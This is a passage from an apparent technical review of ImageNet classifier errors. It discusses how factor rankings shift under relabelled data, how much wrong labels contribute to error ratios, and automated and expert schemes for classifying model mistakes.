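Texture, subcategory and shape are the three hardest factors under ReaL, and colour, background, pattern and pose stay near the bottom. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.73, so the overall pattern holds. Object blocking changes the most, falling from third to twelfth.

Both rankings use nearly the same photographs, so chance in which 80 pictures make up the object-blocking group can't explain much of its fall. Many of the answers that counted as failures on these pictures must be acceptable under ReaL, probably because the models named the object in front while the official class was the object behind it. Still, 80 images are too few to show that this is typical of blocked objects. A few images can also move a small group several places in the middle of the list, where factors may be only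 a point or two apart.

Person blocking instead rises from eighth to fourth. Many of the things blocking the view in this group, such as hands, have no ImageNet class, so the ReaL labels seldom add a second acceptable answer. The evidence that occlusion is hard for models now comes mainly from these 60 images and from tests outside ImageNet, such as the pasted cut-outs in OOD-CV-v2.

Multiple objects falls from fourth to eighth, as one would expect when the scoring rule accepts any of several objects. ReImageNet allows a much larger test, with 15,279 images that have several labels, including the official one. EVA-02 fails on 3.3% of these images and 3.1% of comparable single-label images, so crowded pictures are hardly a problem for it once any correct answer counts. DINOv3 fails on 9.7% of the images with several labels and 5.9% of those with one, so scoring does not fully explain the difficulty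 for some models.

### How much wrong labels add to an error ratio

The official labels and the models could be weak on the same factors for two reasons. An object with an unusual texture may be hard for both crowd workers and models to recognise. Or the official label may be wrong, so that the annotator used prototypes of the wrong class, as with the plate of fish labelled "restaurant".

A rough calculation shows how much the wrong labels could contribute. Guo found that a typical ImageNet classifier fails on about 53% of mislabelled images. If 11.1% of all labels are wrong, this accounts for 5.9 points of the error of a model with 84% accuracy, and the model fails on 11.4% of correctly labelled images. Now suppose that labels are wrong twice as often on texture images, which is plausible because they do about as badly there as the best models, and that unusual textures cause no trouble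 of their own. Then

error rate on texture images = 0.222 × 53% + 0.778 × 11.4% = 20.6%

which gives an error ratio of 1.29. The vision transformer that Idrissi and colleagues studied, which has this accuracy, has a ratio of about 2.1 on texture. To produce that ratio alone, wrong labels would have to affect about 53% of the texture images. Under these assumptions, label errors explain about a quarter of the excess over 1, and the rest needs another explanation.

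Label errors probably explain more of the shared failures for newer models, because label errors make up a larger share of those models' mistakes. Correcting the labels doesn't fully solve this, since models still do badly on mislabelled images when scored with the new labels. Under ReImageNet, EVA-02 fails on 3% of images whose official label was right and 66% of those whose official label was wrong. The wrongly labelled images are only 9% of those scored but account for two thirds of EVA-02's remaining mistakes. If a factor's images were mislabelled twice as often as average, this alone would give EVA-02 an error ratio of about 1.6 for that factor, even with corrected labels.

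Some of these images would be hard to classify even with correct labels, such as those of lookalike snakes. EVA-02 also appears to have learned patterns in ImageNet's labelling. Based on Volkov and colleagues' accuracy figures, it gives the official label on at least a third of the images where they consider that label wrong. Training images with the same mistakes could teach a model to call a sidewinder a horned viper. This also helps explain why the new labels raised EVA-02's accuracy by only 0.05 points, compared with 5.1 points for GPT-5.4, which relies less on ImageNet's labels.

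Wrong labels can therefore distort comparisons between families as well. Guo checked this on ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that a CLIP model misclassifies in all 324 crops tested. About half of the set comes from ImageNet's validation images, and 32% of those have no correct label. On this half, zero-shot models scored 12.5 points below what their ImageNet accuracy predicts. With corrected labels, the gap shrank to 8.4 points, so wrong labels accounted for about a third of it. The effect may be smaller on other test sets, because these images were chosen for a CLIP model's errors.

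A better test of the factor ranking would use only the images whose official label is correct according to both relabellings. There are about 39,000 of these, or four fifths of the images with a definite annotation. If texture were still the hardest factor on these images, wrong labels couldn't be the reason. Guo did not sort the images by factor, and Idrissi and colleagues scored the models on mislabelled and correctly labelled images together.

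### Sorting mistakes by cause

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed every apparent mistake that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy made on 20,000 validation images. Experts had already listed several acceptable classes for these images. A panel of five reviewers found that in 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes, the answer was acceptable or unclear, or the label was faulty. In one case, the model had called an insect a fly when its official class was "bee", but the insect was a bee-fly, which is a kind of fly. The panel sorted the other 378 mistakes into four types.

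| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Fine-grained: the answer is a similar class | 64.0% | A wall clock called a sundial |
| Fine-grained, but the object has no ImageNet class | 14.3% | A chinchilla called a hamster |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an absent object | 13.8% | A desk scene called a desktop computer |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove called a hamper |

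The panel judged 40.7% of the mistakes to be major, meaning a person who understands the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. So wrong labels don't explain all the mistakes, even for a very accurate model.

In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) automated this sorting and applied it to 962 models. Their program first accepts answers that are correct but missing from the official labels. It then tests each remaining mistake against the four types, from least to most serious, and assigns the first that fits, or counts the mistake as a severe failure if none does. To find fine-grained mistakes, for example, it uses 161 groups of classes that an untrained person could confuse.

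The share of severe failures fell as accuracy rose. For images of man-made objects, it fell about three times as fast once models passed roughly 80% top-1 accuracy. Models trained on larger datasets had a smaller share of severe failures than other models with the same accuracy. Convolutional networks and transformers differed only slightly.

The size of the fall depends on the program's rules, which favour milder explanations. For the transformer that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, the program counted 62 of the 378 mistakes as severe, while the panel judged about 154 to be major. When the program assigned one of the four types, it agreed with the panel 73% of the time.

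The hardest factors can stay the same even if mistakes become less serious as models improve, because a factor describes the photograph, whereas the type of mistake depends on how the model's answer relates to the correct one. Suppose two models fail on a photograph of a shorn sheep that an annotator marked for texture. One calls it another hoofed animal, a fine-grained mistake, and the other calls it a piece of furniture, a severe failure. In a factor profile, each mistake counts as one failure on texture.

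A small example shows how both results can be true. A weak model makes 300 mistakes on 1,000 images, including 60 on the 100 texture images. A better model makes 150, including 30 on the texture images. Both have an error ratio of 2 on texture, because their error rate on those images is twice their overall rate. Severe failures could fall from 120 for the weak model to 15 for the better one, or from 40% of all mistakes to 10%, without changing either ratio.

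The two schemes can also give different impressions of the same weakness. Background is one of the easier factors on ImageNet-X, yet Peychev and colleagues found that spurious correlations explain up to 15% of the best models' mistakes on man-made objects. An ImageNet-X annotator ticks background only when the surroundings are unusual, so a low error ratio on background doesn't mean that models ignore it. The desk scene in the table, for example, probably misled the model because its surroundings were typical of a desktop computer. Fine-grained mistakes depend largely on which classes ImageNet includes, and a model can confuse two similar breeds of dog even in an ordinary photograph.

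Researchers could connect the two approaches by counting the types of mistake within each factor. This would show, for example, whether mistakes on texture images are becoming milder. But the best models make too few mistakes for such a count. Texture is the top factor for about 0.6% of validation images, or roughly 113 of the 20,000 that Vasudevan and colleagues used. A model with 2% error overall and twice that rate on texture images would fail on about five of them.
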